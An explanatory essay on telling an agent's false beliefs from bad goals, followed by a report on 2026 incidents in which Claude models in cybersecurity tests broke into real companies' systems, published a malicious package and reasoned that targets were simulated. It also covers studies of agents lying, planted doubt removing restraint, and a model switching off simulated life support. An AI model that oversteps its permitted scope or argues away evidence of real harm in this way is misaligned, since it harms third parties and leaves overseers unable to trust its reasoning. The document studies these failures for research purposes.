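| No pizzas in yards | Plans well, from a faulty map, for the reverse of its goal |

Watching the drone in more places would not help, because the observer already knows what it would do in every state. Whatever an assistant does to serve the agent's goal, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the assistant's loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

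When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table's three middle rows, so those pairs are close to the minimum length. The pair in the last row differs from the pair in the first by two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish a goal from its opposite.

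They also argue that, at least for humans, the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, and it seems weaker for a drone, because the shortest description of the drone's flights may well be a goal, a map and a planning method. Even then, relabelling that description gives degenerate pairs that are about as short, so simplicity still doesn't favour the reasonable pair. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the reasonable pair is very short.

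### Assumptions that break the tie

People still judge one another's goals constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these *normative assumptions* do not come from observation. If we assume only that each of the two drones described at the start plans competently for one stable goal, several tests can tell them apart.

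| Test | Wants a yard, has a wrong map | Wants a road, sees correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the map | Flies to the yard | Still flies to the road |
| Send it to a correctly mapped address | Delivers to the yard | Looks for a road |
| Replace the highway with gardens, leave the map alone | Drops the pizza there | Goes elsewhere |

The correction test in the first row can mislead in both directions. A drone that doesn't believe the new map keeps flying to the highway and looks as if it wants roads. But if a drone does want roads and knows its operator is watching, it may deliver to the yard until she stops watching.

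The other way to tell a false belief from a wrong goal is to assume either the drone's beliefs or its goal, and infer the other from its choices. The conclusion then depends on the assumption being right. An observer who assumes the drone has a correct map will conclude that it wants roads, even if the map is wrong.

### Estimating beliefs and goals together

An observer who knows neither can put probabilities on both. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general formula. Let $g$ be the goal, and let $a$, $b$ and $s$ be the full histories of the agent's actions, its beliefs and the states of the world, with a subscript marking a single step. In condensed form,

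$$P(g,b\mid a)\;\propto\;P(g)\,\sum_{s}\,P(s_0,b_0)\,\prod_{t\ge 1}\,P(a_t\mid g,b_{t-1})\;P(s_t,b_t\mid a_t,s_{t-1}).$$

The observer considers every combination of a goal and a history of beliefs, and weights each by how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicts the actions. Suppose one map entry in a thousand is wrong and one drone in ten thousand has an operator who wants pizzas on roads. After one drop on a highway, a false belief is about ten times as probable as a bad goal. If the drone then does the same at a second address, a false belief would require two independent map errors, which have a probability of one in a million. A bad goal is now about a hundred times as probable as a false belief.

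That reversal depends on the errors being independent. If one fault shifted every address on the map by fifty metres, it would explain the second drop as easily as the first, and the odds would stay at ten to one. The observer therefore needs a theory of how the agent's errors arise, and much of the research has aimed to provide one.

An older approach treats every mistake as a random slip. The agent takes an action of value $V(a)$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V(a)}$, so it usually chooses well but sometimes errs. This approach fails when an agent repeats a mistake. If a drone slips on 1% of deliveries, ten slips in a row at the same address have a probability of $10^{-20}$, so the observer will conclude that the drone is aiming for roads, even though a single wrong map entry would explain all ten.

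*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models agents that make systematic mistakes. These agents can have false beliefs, and they can also discount the future inconsistently, so that they give in to a temptation they had planned to resist. The method uses these models to infer preferences, beliefs and biases from choices. Suppose someone walks across town to a noodle bar that closed last week and then eats a burger next door. An observer who assumes he knew about the closure will think he crossed town for the burger, but the model can infer that he wanted noodles and did not know the bar had closed. In an experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also explained them by systematic errors. This supports the method as an account of how people interpret each other, but it does not show that their interpretations are right.

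Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first infer a person's beliefs from tasks where her goal is known, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in other tasks, whereas Evans and colleagues infer everything at once. (Levine here is Sergey Levine, not the author of the survey.) They assume that a person acts nearly optimally for the rules she believes in, even if those rules are false. For example, a pilot might think each tap on the controls moves a drone one metre, when it really moves two. Sent to a pad four metres away, she taps four times and overshoots. Because the observer knows where she was going, he can work out what she believes about the controls. If she later taps six times towards a target he doesn't know, he can infer that she means to travel six metres rather than twelve, and an assistant can stop the drone there. Simulations and a study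 with 12 participants supported the approach. It requires a period in which the goal is known, and the false belief must stay the same afterwards.

Later work covers other kinds of mistake, such as poor planning. In an experiment by Alanqary and colleagues, an agent in a maze wanted a red gem behind two locked doors, but it used its only key on the first door and got stuck. As soon as it opened that door, the 18 participants included in the analysis recognised that it wanted the red gem. The estimates of a model that allowed only random slips shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. Alanqary and colleagues' model, in which agents plan only a few steps ahead, correlated at 0.87 with people's judgements across 16 such sequences.

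However, their model assumes that the agent and observer have the same beliefs about the maze, so it attributes the failure to poor planning. An agent that falsely believed the second door was open would have made the same moves. The 2024 paper with the general formula similarly assumes that the agent always knows the true state, which makes the calculation manageable but rules out false beliefs.

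*MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions for AI systems, includes false beliefs. In one type of question, a person is about to open a container that does not hold the object they are supposed to be looking for. In another, a person who still hasn't found anything doesn't go back to check a container they walked past, which suggests they don't think the object is in it. Each question tests whether a system can infer the goal given the belief, or the belief given the goal, which is easier than inferring both.

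### What a competent agent's choices reveal

If the goal is known and the agent is competent, its choices can reveal a lot about its beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents that keep choosing well when someone changes their environment, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their method resembles the operator's lottery in that the experimenter varies a probability she controls and looks for the value at which the agent's choice changes.

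Suppose a program chooses between two treatments for an illness that either of two germs can cause. Treatment 1 works only against the first germ and treatment 2 only against the second. The program scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. An experimenter wants to know the probability $r$ that the program assigns to the first germ in patients she has vaccinated. The program gives these patients treatment 1, which shows only that $r$ is above one half.

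She now mixes in simulated patients who certainly have the second germ. She tells the program that the next patient comes from the vaccinated group with probability $q$ and is one of the simulated patients otherwise. The two treatments are then worth

$$\text{treatment 1: }\;qr\qquad\qquad\text{treatment 2: }\;q(1-r)+(1-q)=1-qr.$$

As she lowers $q$, the program switches to treatment 2 at $q^*=1/(2r)$, where the two treatments are equal. If it switches at 0.625, its estimate $r$ is 80%. If it switches at 0.83 for patients she has left unvaccinated, its estimate for them is 60%. These estimates differ, so the program chooses as if vaccination affects which germ a patient gets.

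Richens and Everitt repeat this step for every variable to prove that an optimal agent's choices determine the full causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the agent's choices fall short of the best by at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The proof assumes that the agent's decisions do not change the environment and that the agent knows which change the experimenter has made. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much outcomes vary but not their average.

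The calculation also requires the experimenter to know the utility function. Suppose the program values curing the first germ three times as much as curing the second. It then switches when $3qr=1-qr$, so a switch at 0.625 means that $r$ is only 40%. A program that thinks the first germ is likely and one that values curing it more make the same choices. In this example the experimenter could tell the two programs apart by using only simulated patients. If she tells the program how likely each germ is, the program that values both cures equally will switch at 50% and the other at 25%. But she must then assume that the program believes her.

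The theorem also concerns agents that succeed, so the model it recovers matches the real environment. Levine illustrates this with a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat turns the air conditioner up, which makes the room colder still. A device that kept the room warm through every such rewiring would have to keep track of what its signals do. The pizza drone fails as the thermostat does, with a loss of 200 at the mislabelled address, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about its beliefs there.

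### Agents that pursue several steps

Most agents of interest do change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that sees the full state of a finite world and receives goals made up of several sub-goals in sequence. The agent must achieve every goal of up to $n$ steps with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible success rate. They prove that its policy alone then determines the probability $P$ of each transition in the environment, with an error of at most

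$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again uses forced choices. For example, a drone might have to commit to one of two goals. It can meet the first only if the wind blows it off course at most three times in ten crossings, and the second only if the wind does so more than three times. Its choice shows which outcome it considers more likely, and varying the threshold shows roughly how strong it believes the wind is.

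| Actual probability | Steps in the goal | Error bound, perfect agent | Error bound, a quarter of the best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 201 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

An agent that can pursue long goals must have learned a lot about common events, even if it usually fails. In the last row, however, the bound is six times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand event, such as the pizza drone's disaster, as impossible.

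Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that we can infer nothing about the environment from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. They also tested their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

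For false beliefs, the most useful result is a variation on the theorem. If the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own world-model*, whether or not that model is true, the same procedure recovers the agent's model instead of the actual environment. An investigator could then compare that model with the facts and find the mislabelled address. She would have to assume that the agent has a world-model, acts consistently with it, and pursues the goals she sets. A hidden preference for roads, for example, would distort every answer she got from a drone.

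An agent's competence at new goals also reveals less about its beliefs than its competence in new environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly for any goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. If it has the causation backwards, the error may not show in its behaviour until the environment changes.

Their proof covers only agents that can see the whole state, which the drone cannot. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) address the harder case of agents that see only part of the state. The second paper concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.

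### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can sometimes examine an AI system's internal workings as well as its actions. A *probe* is a small program trained to read a fact from a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and in which researchers found a representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

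The same experiment on the drone would be a correction test that doesn't require persuading it. If a probe reads "yard" while the drone hovers over the highway, and changing that internal representation to "road" sends the drone home, a false belief is the better explanation, because a drone that wanted to be over roads should already represent the highway as a road. Probes can also find knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might know its environment well and still plan badly, in which case their method could miss what it knows.

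They also note that researchers usually decide in advance which facts to look for, that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the network, the probe or both, and that a probe may need retraining when the network or its surroundings change. False beliefs add another problem. Where the map is right, the drone's beliefs always match the truth, so a probe trained only on those addresses may learn to detect the road itself instead of the drone's belief about it. Researchers would need training examples in which the drone is known to be mistaken, and identifying those is the original problem. Altering activations is not yet dependable either, and Levine describes current techniques as often brittle.

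Many language models also write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they act. According to Levine, even the engineers who design an AI system often have no other way to understand its thinking. When hundreds of AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned about how to do it. Such text can state both a goal and the premise behind it, which an action never does. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which makes them much harder to monitor.

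Written reasoning is still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. It helps an observer only if they assume that the agent usually writes what it believes, and that assumption is central to the dispute over what Claude models wrote during the 2026 attacks. How much the reasoning helps depends on what an agent with a bad goal would have written. Suppose a mistaken drone would write "there is a yard below" 95% of the time. If a drone that wanted roads expected someone to read its reasoning, it might write the same thing 60% of the time as an excuse, and the sentence would multiply the odds of a false belief over a bad goal by only about 1.6. If it expected no reader and would write the sentence 1% of the time, the sentence would multiply those odds by 95.

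## Language models that took real systems for a simulation

Several Claude language models broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026 while their developer, Anthropic, was testing them. In their written reasoning, the models mostly described their targets as part of an exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) largely took this reasoning at face value, but by September the company no longer did.

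### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face. The review found three incidents across six runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's system and find hidden information, the "flag".

The prompt falsely told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, had left the models with access. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models lacked the filters that block cyberattacks in the released products, but they had received their usual safety training.

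Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data.

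Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognise the issuers of the security certificates and the date was in 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model mistook the automated scanners among them for scripted actors. It used credentials from one of the fifteen systems to enter a security company's database, and was preparing another package when the session timed out.

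The third model was an internal research prototype. Its target went offline partway through the exercise, and it spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It found evidence for this, such as a genuine certificate, and against it, such as some replies that seemed too fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet and that nearby machines belonged to other contestants. After breaking into one, it recognised the name of a real company, decided that the company was out of bounds, and stopped.

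### The first reading

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. The models had done what the exercise required, mostly while holding a false belief that the company called "arguably" reasonable. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings). Anthropic noted that the most recent model had stopped by itself, but warned that three unrelated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

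This reading fits Mythos 5 and the research model better than it fits Opus 4.7. The stated error of the first two was about whether the situation was real. Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real but wrong about what the organisers of the exercise had allowed, so telling it that the company existed would not have corrected its error.

### What changed in September

In its September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. It treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its thinking passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone outside the exercise in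 only 1%, though it never called the environment simulated. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

More importantly, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now also used experiments, and concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that favour carrying on. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

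| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Beliefs | Most of the models believed the systems were simulated | Biased reasoning supported that conclusion, and Mythos 5 may not have fully held it |
| Diagnosis | Closer to an operational failure | An operational failure that exposed misaligned behaviour |
| The research model's decision to stop | An encouraging sign | Possibly luck |
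| Goals beyond the task | No evidence of any | No evidence of any |

Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### Did Mythos 5 believe what it wrote?

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% as coming from real systems. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

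This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. An agent that trusted the statement would interpret the same evidence differently. Suppose the statement makes a simulation a thousand times as likely as the real internet, and each clue is four times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. One clue leaves the odds at 250 to 1 in favour of a simulation, but five independent clues make them about even. A reasonable agent therefore could not keep dismissing such clues unless it thought that a good replica would produce them all.

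Mythos 5 became less willing to admit that its actions might affect real systems as the clues accumulated. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether this was possible. About 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility shortly after it committed to its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13%).

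Its answers under questioning were also inconsistent. It once put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead in that case, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Among cases where it had admitted some chance of real harm, the same challenge led it to claim certainty that there was none in 56%, and to stop or scale back in only 7%. Even with a sincere estimate of 5%, an agent should stop if it considers a real attack more than 19 times as bad as finding the flag is good.

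The most informative experiments came close to the correction test. The researchers edited the output the model had seen so that the internet looked more clearly real, then reran the model from just before it committed to the plan. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as it did without the edit. Only an explicit line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

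The goal therefore depended on the belief, since certainty that the belief was false could remove the goal, but doubt had little effect. A false belief alone would not explain this, because an agent that cared enough about the possible victims should also have responded to a higher risk of harming them.

Mythos 5 was also less likely to stop if it had kept acting after a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

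Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into sentences. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool found an internal signal that it was real in 44. The tool's output can include invented details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

### The research model and Opus 4.7

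The research model looked more sincere, since it ran tests and changed its mind. When a questioner suggested that it had judged the evidence unfairly, it always conceded at least part of the point, and in 28% of its answers it also concluded that the environment was real.

The model rarely repeated its decision to stop. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the company's name was replaced with a made-up one, and it always stopped when the researchers added to its reasoning a statement that the target was real. Recognising that the target was real therefore mattered, but the model usually failed to reach that conclusion for itself.

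In another experiment, the researchers showed the research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It never attacked the real systems it had been looking at, but it always began to search for other targets it could regard as simulated. Correcting one belief removed the goal derived from it, and the model then looked for another belief that would allow it to continue. Giving it permission to abandon the task worked better. When it had a working way to give up, it always gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

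For Opus 4.7, the belief that mattered was about permission. The researchers replayed its attack with different additions to what it saw:

| Added information | Replays in which it acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

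Without such additions, Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When asked directly, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised. When asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it did not have permission. It apparently had the knowledge to correct its belief but didn't use it.

### How much a convenient belief excuses

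Even after the September assessment, some commentators mainly blamed factors outside the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an environment that accidentally misled the models, and points out that all four incidents occurred in tests from the same supplier. This view has good support. The models' instructions were false, and the exercise required them to attack something. Such exercises also often include realistic details, so a convincing website did not prove that the models had left the simulation.

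Critics of the July account replied that models can adopt whatever belief lets them finish a task. They also objected that a model's written reasoning doesn't establish what it believes, and that the research model had already done a lot before it stopped. The September experiments support much of this criticism.

The dispute is about whether beliefs shape aims or aims shape beliefs. Hume blamed the judgment when a desire rests on a false supposition, but he was describing desires that follow beliefs. If the desire to finish a task helps to produce the belief, the mistake comes partly from the aim. Better information may then help little, as happened when the research model went looking for new targets. Opus 4.7 had no false belief that its target was simulated, so it cannot be excused on that ground.

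A separate incident suggests that models can reason this way without a false instruction. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi note in *Trilemma* (2026) that the institute's report describes agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people.

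On balance, there is strong evidence that Mythos 5 and the research model reasoned in a biased way, but only weak evidence that either was insincere. Almost all of this evidence comes from the models' developer, Anthropic, which relied heavily on other language models to classify the answers. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

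### Arguing a doubt away

Language models also reason their way to convenient beliefs about things other than simulations. Taraz and colleagues built a simulated company in which personal AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two of the agents read in private messages that the employees they represent want to avoid a colleague who has harassed people. The two agents must keep this secret while another agent presses them for reasons.

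Of 140 agents built on seven openly available models, 135 tried to get their employee away from the colleague, and 41 of these made false claims in doing so. Twenty of the 41 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those 20 then found reasons to dismiss that doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true.

Adding an instruction never to lie barely changed the number of false claims, but the number made without any acknowledgement rose from 9 to 16 per 100 agents. Taraz and colleagues call this a small effect. The instruction may have discouraged agents from voicing doubt instead of from lying. The study covers only one scenario, so its rates may not apply elsewhere.

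### Reproducing the behaviour in simulation

To measure how common the problem is, Anthropic built a test that imitated the capture-the-flag incidents and could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Another test gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could finish only by crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on this test too, but its chart shows 70% for Sonnet 4.6, an older model.

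In every harmful run of the first test, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 thought the whole environment was simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people or accounts on them were bots or actors.

These conclusions were correct, which limits what the test can establish. A model that behaves badly because it has spotted a simulation might behave well on the real internet, or it might mistake the real internet for a simulation too. Anthropic also used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The difference between models is therefore better evidence than any of the percentages alone.

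### The search for a cause in training

Models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many training environments are simulations. That assumption would usually have been right during training, so it need not involve wishful thinking. Anthropic is more concerned about models going on to conclude that harmful actions are acceptable because the situation is simulated.

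It found some examples of that step in the training of Mythos 5, mostly in faulty computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. In one, the model used a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway. These cases made up only about 0.025% of training episodes and became rarer as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that training steadily rewarded the excuse.

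Anthropic also scored models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. Most older models did worse than Mythos 5, with averages of up to 5.9, so the measure does not explain why Mythos 5 was involved in the most worrying incident.

A decision Anthropic made in training Mythos 5 may partly explain this behavior. The company had early versions of exercises that give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake,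 but says it has not found a definitive cause.

### Varying what a model believes

Other researchers have changed a model's beliefs about its situation directly. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a classic psychology experiment on group loyalty with 64 agents. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 was roughly even, and lower-numbered columns favoured the agent's own group. The researchers varied how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained, and whether the agents thought the other group was human.

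| What the agents were told about the other group | Loses double | Loses the same | Loses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are AI agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| They are human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| They are human, with doubt planted in the agent's profile | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| They are human, with doubt planted in its memory | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |

Each number is the average column chosen when one recipient came from each group. The agents favoured their own group over other AI agents but treated their own group and supposed humans almost equally. When the researchers planted doubt about whether the others were human, the favouritism returned. It was slight when the doubt was in the profile, but in two of the three conditions with altered memories it was as strong as it had been against AI agents. The agents were already biased, and the doubt removed a restraint that they applied only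 to people. As in the reproductions above, the doubt was justified, because the counterparts were simulated. Wang and colleagues caution that dividing points in a laboratory may not predict harm in real use.

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested agents that ran life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat. After a period of normal operation, the agent began to receive messages with arguments that keeping the crew alive was not its job, in some cases on the grounds that the habitat was only a rehearsal. Of 893 episodes with eleven models, 720 passed technical checks.

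Before any such message arrived, Grok 4.7's reasoning referred to a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes. The reasoning of its predecessor, Grok 4.6, did so in 11 of 140. Across three versions of GPT-6, the rate ranged from 1 of 33 episodes to 25 of 74. Claude and GPT-5.6 models returned no reasoning to examine.

Grok 4.7's actions depended on the apparent authority of the messages, not on whether it noticed the simulation. When the system prompt presented the messages as the agent's own assignment, it switched off life support in all six episodes, after mentioning a simulation in five of them. When the prompt presented identical messages as coming from a peer, it again mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes but never switched anything off. Habdank counted only certain words, so an agent may have recognised the simulation without using them, and each group had only six episodes.

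A Claude Sonnet 5 agent in the same experiment refused as soon as the messages began. It wrote that it could not independently tell whether the crew were real, and did not need to, because "the board reads the same either way".

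## Design measures that limit the harm of false beliefs

The Claude agent that refused to switch off life support did not need to find out whether its crew was real, because the right action was the same either way. The pizza drone, however, has to act on some belief about what is below it, because it should drop its pizza over a yard but take it home if it is over a road. Its designers can make it gather more evidence, choose more cautiously, look for signs that its model is wrong, or defer to a person, and they can also limit what it is able to believe.

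### Checking before acting

Suppose the drone has a camera that reliably shows what is below, and using it costs 1. As before, a pizza in a yard is worth 10, one on a road −200, and one taken home 0. After looking, the drone drops the pizza over a yard and otherwise goes home. If $p$ is its probability of a yard, its options are worth

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{drop at once:}\quad&10p-200(1-p)\\
\text{check first:}\quad&10p-1\\
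\text{go home:}\quad&0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Checking avoids a loss of 200 with probability $1-p$, so it beats dropping at once only if $200(1-p)>1$, which means that $p$ is below 99.5%. It beats going home if $p$ is above 10%. At $p = 99.9\%$, the drone expects 9.79 from dropping and 8.99 from checking, so it drops without checking. If it is actually over the highway, its false belief causes both the harmful drop and the failure to check, and checking would have saved 199.

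A drone this confident would look if the check cost less than 0.2 or if the penalty for a road were above 1,000. But a drone that was certain would not look, however low the cost or high the penalty.

An unreliable check can be worthless even if it uses no resources. Suppose the camera reports a road 90% of the time when the drone is over a road and 5% of the time when it is over a yard. A report of a road is 18 times as likely over a road as over a yard, but the drone needs evidence for which that ratio is about 50 to change its decision, so it would drop the pizza whatever the camera reported. Consulting the same map again would repeat the error. Even a reliable check is useless if the drone's commitment strategy keeps the goal after an unfavorable result.

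The designer can instead make the check compulsory. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the map is wrong, not on how confident the drone is. The check is worthwhile if more than one label in 200 is wrong. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the check causes an average net loss of 0.8 per delivery.

### Preparing for the worst model

A designer who doubts the drone's 99.9% can give it a set $\mathcal M$ of world-models instead of one. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest:

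$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\in\mathcal M}\;V_M(\pi).$$

A *robust Markov decision process* applies this idea over many steps. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent plans for the worst of them at every step:

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

where $r$ is the reward.

Suppose the drone must allow for every probability of a yard between some minimum and 99.9%. Dropping and checking are both worth less when a yard is less likely, so the drone acts as if the minimum were the true probability.

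| Lowest probability of a yard | Worst-case value of dropping | Worst-case value of checking | Choice with a camera | Choice without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9.79 | 8.99 | Drop | Drop |
| 99% | 7.9 | 8.9 | Check | Drop |
| 95% | −0.5 | 8.5 | Check | Go home |
| 5% | −189.5 | −0.5 | Go home | Go home |

Lowering the minimum probability of a yard from 99.9% to 99% makes the drone look, which prevents the accident on the highway. A minimum of 99.6% would still be too high. The 99% minimum works even though the actual probability of a yard there is zero, far outside the set, because the set only has to include a model that gives a yard a low enough probability to change the decision.

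Without a camera, a drone with a minimum of 95% takes every pizza home. If the map is right 999 times in a thousand, this gives up an average of 9.79 per delivery. Over many steps, the rule can become even more pessimistic, because the worst model may differ from one step to the next. For example, a drone flying out and back might plan for a headwind in both directions, although a steady wind could not be a headwind both ways.

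The rule also works best when one option is harmless. Going home is worth 0 in every model here, but if the drone carried insulin for someone who urgently needed it, going home could be the worst choice. Somebody also has to choose the set, and if the drone derives it from a margin of error around its own estimate, overconfidence will make the set too narrow.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

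Evidence can sometimes show that all of an agent's models are wrong. The deceptive agent described earlier considered only risks of detection up to 15%, but it was caught 40% of the time, and it never tested whether any of its models fit the evidence. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues developed such a test for a robot that learns what a person wants from how she moves its arm (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020).

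The robot considers a set of cost functions $C_\theta$, where $\theta$ gives the weight of each feature of a movement, such as its distance from the table. Like the older approach to inferring goals, it treats mistakes as random slips, so the person chooses path $x$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,C_\theta(x)}.$$

A higher $\beta$ means fewer slips. Many methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot estimates it together with $\theta$.

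For example, suppose she can choose between a path that costs 0 and one that costs 1. She takes the higher-cost path about 5% of the time if $\beta$ is 3, and half the time if it is 0. If she takes a path that has a high cost under every $\theta$ the robot considers, a low $\beta$ fits her choice best whichever $\theta$ is true. The robot flags a problem when the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every $\theta$. It can then stop and ask her what she meant, or ignore her input.

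In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent efficient movement and distance from the table and the laptop, but not distance from the person. When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right objective. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every objective it could represent.

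The method also made mistakes. From another starting position, some people who kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's ideal path went straight down, so single demonstrations looked like noise. All 12 together still indicated the right objective.

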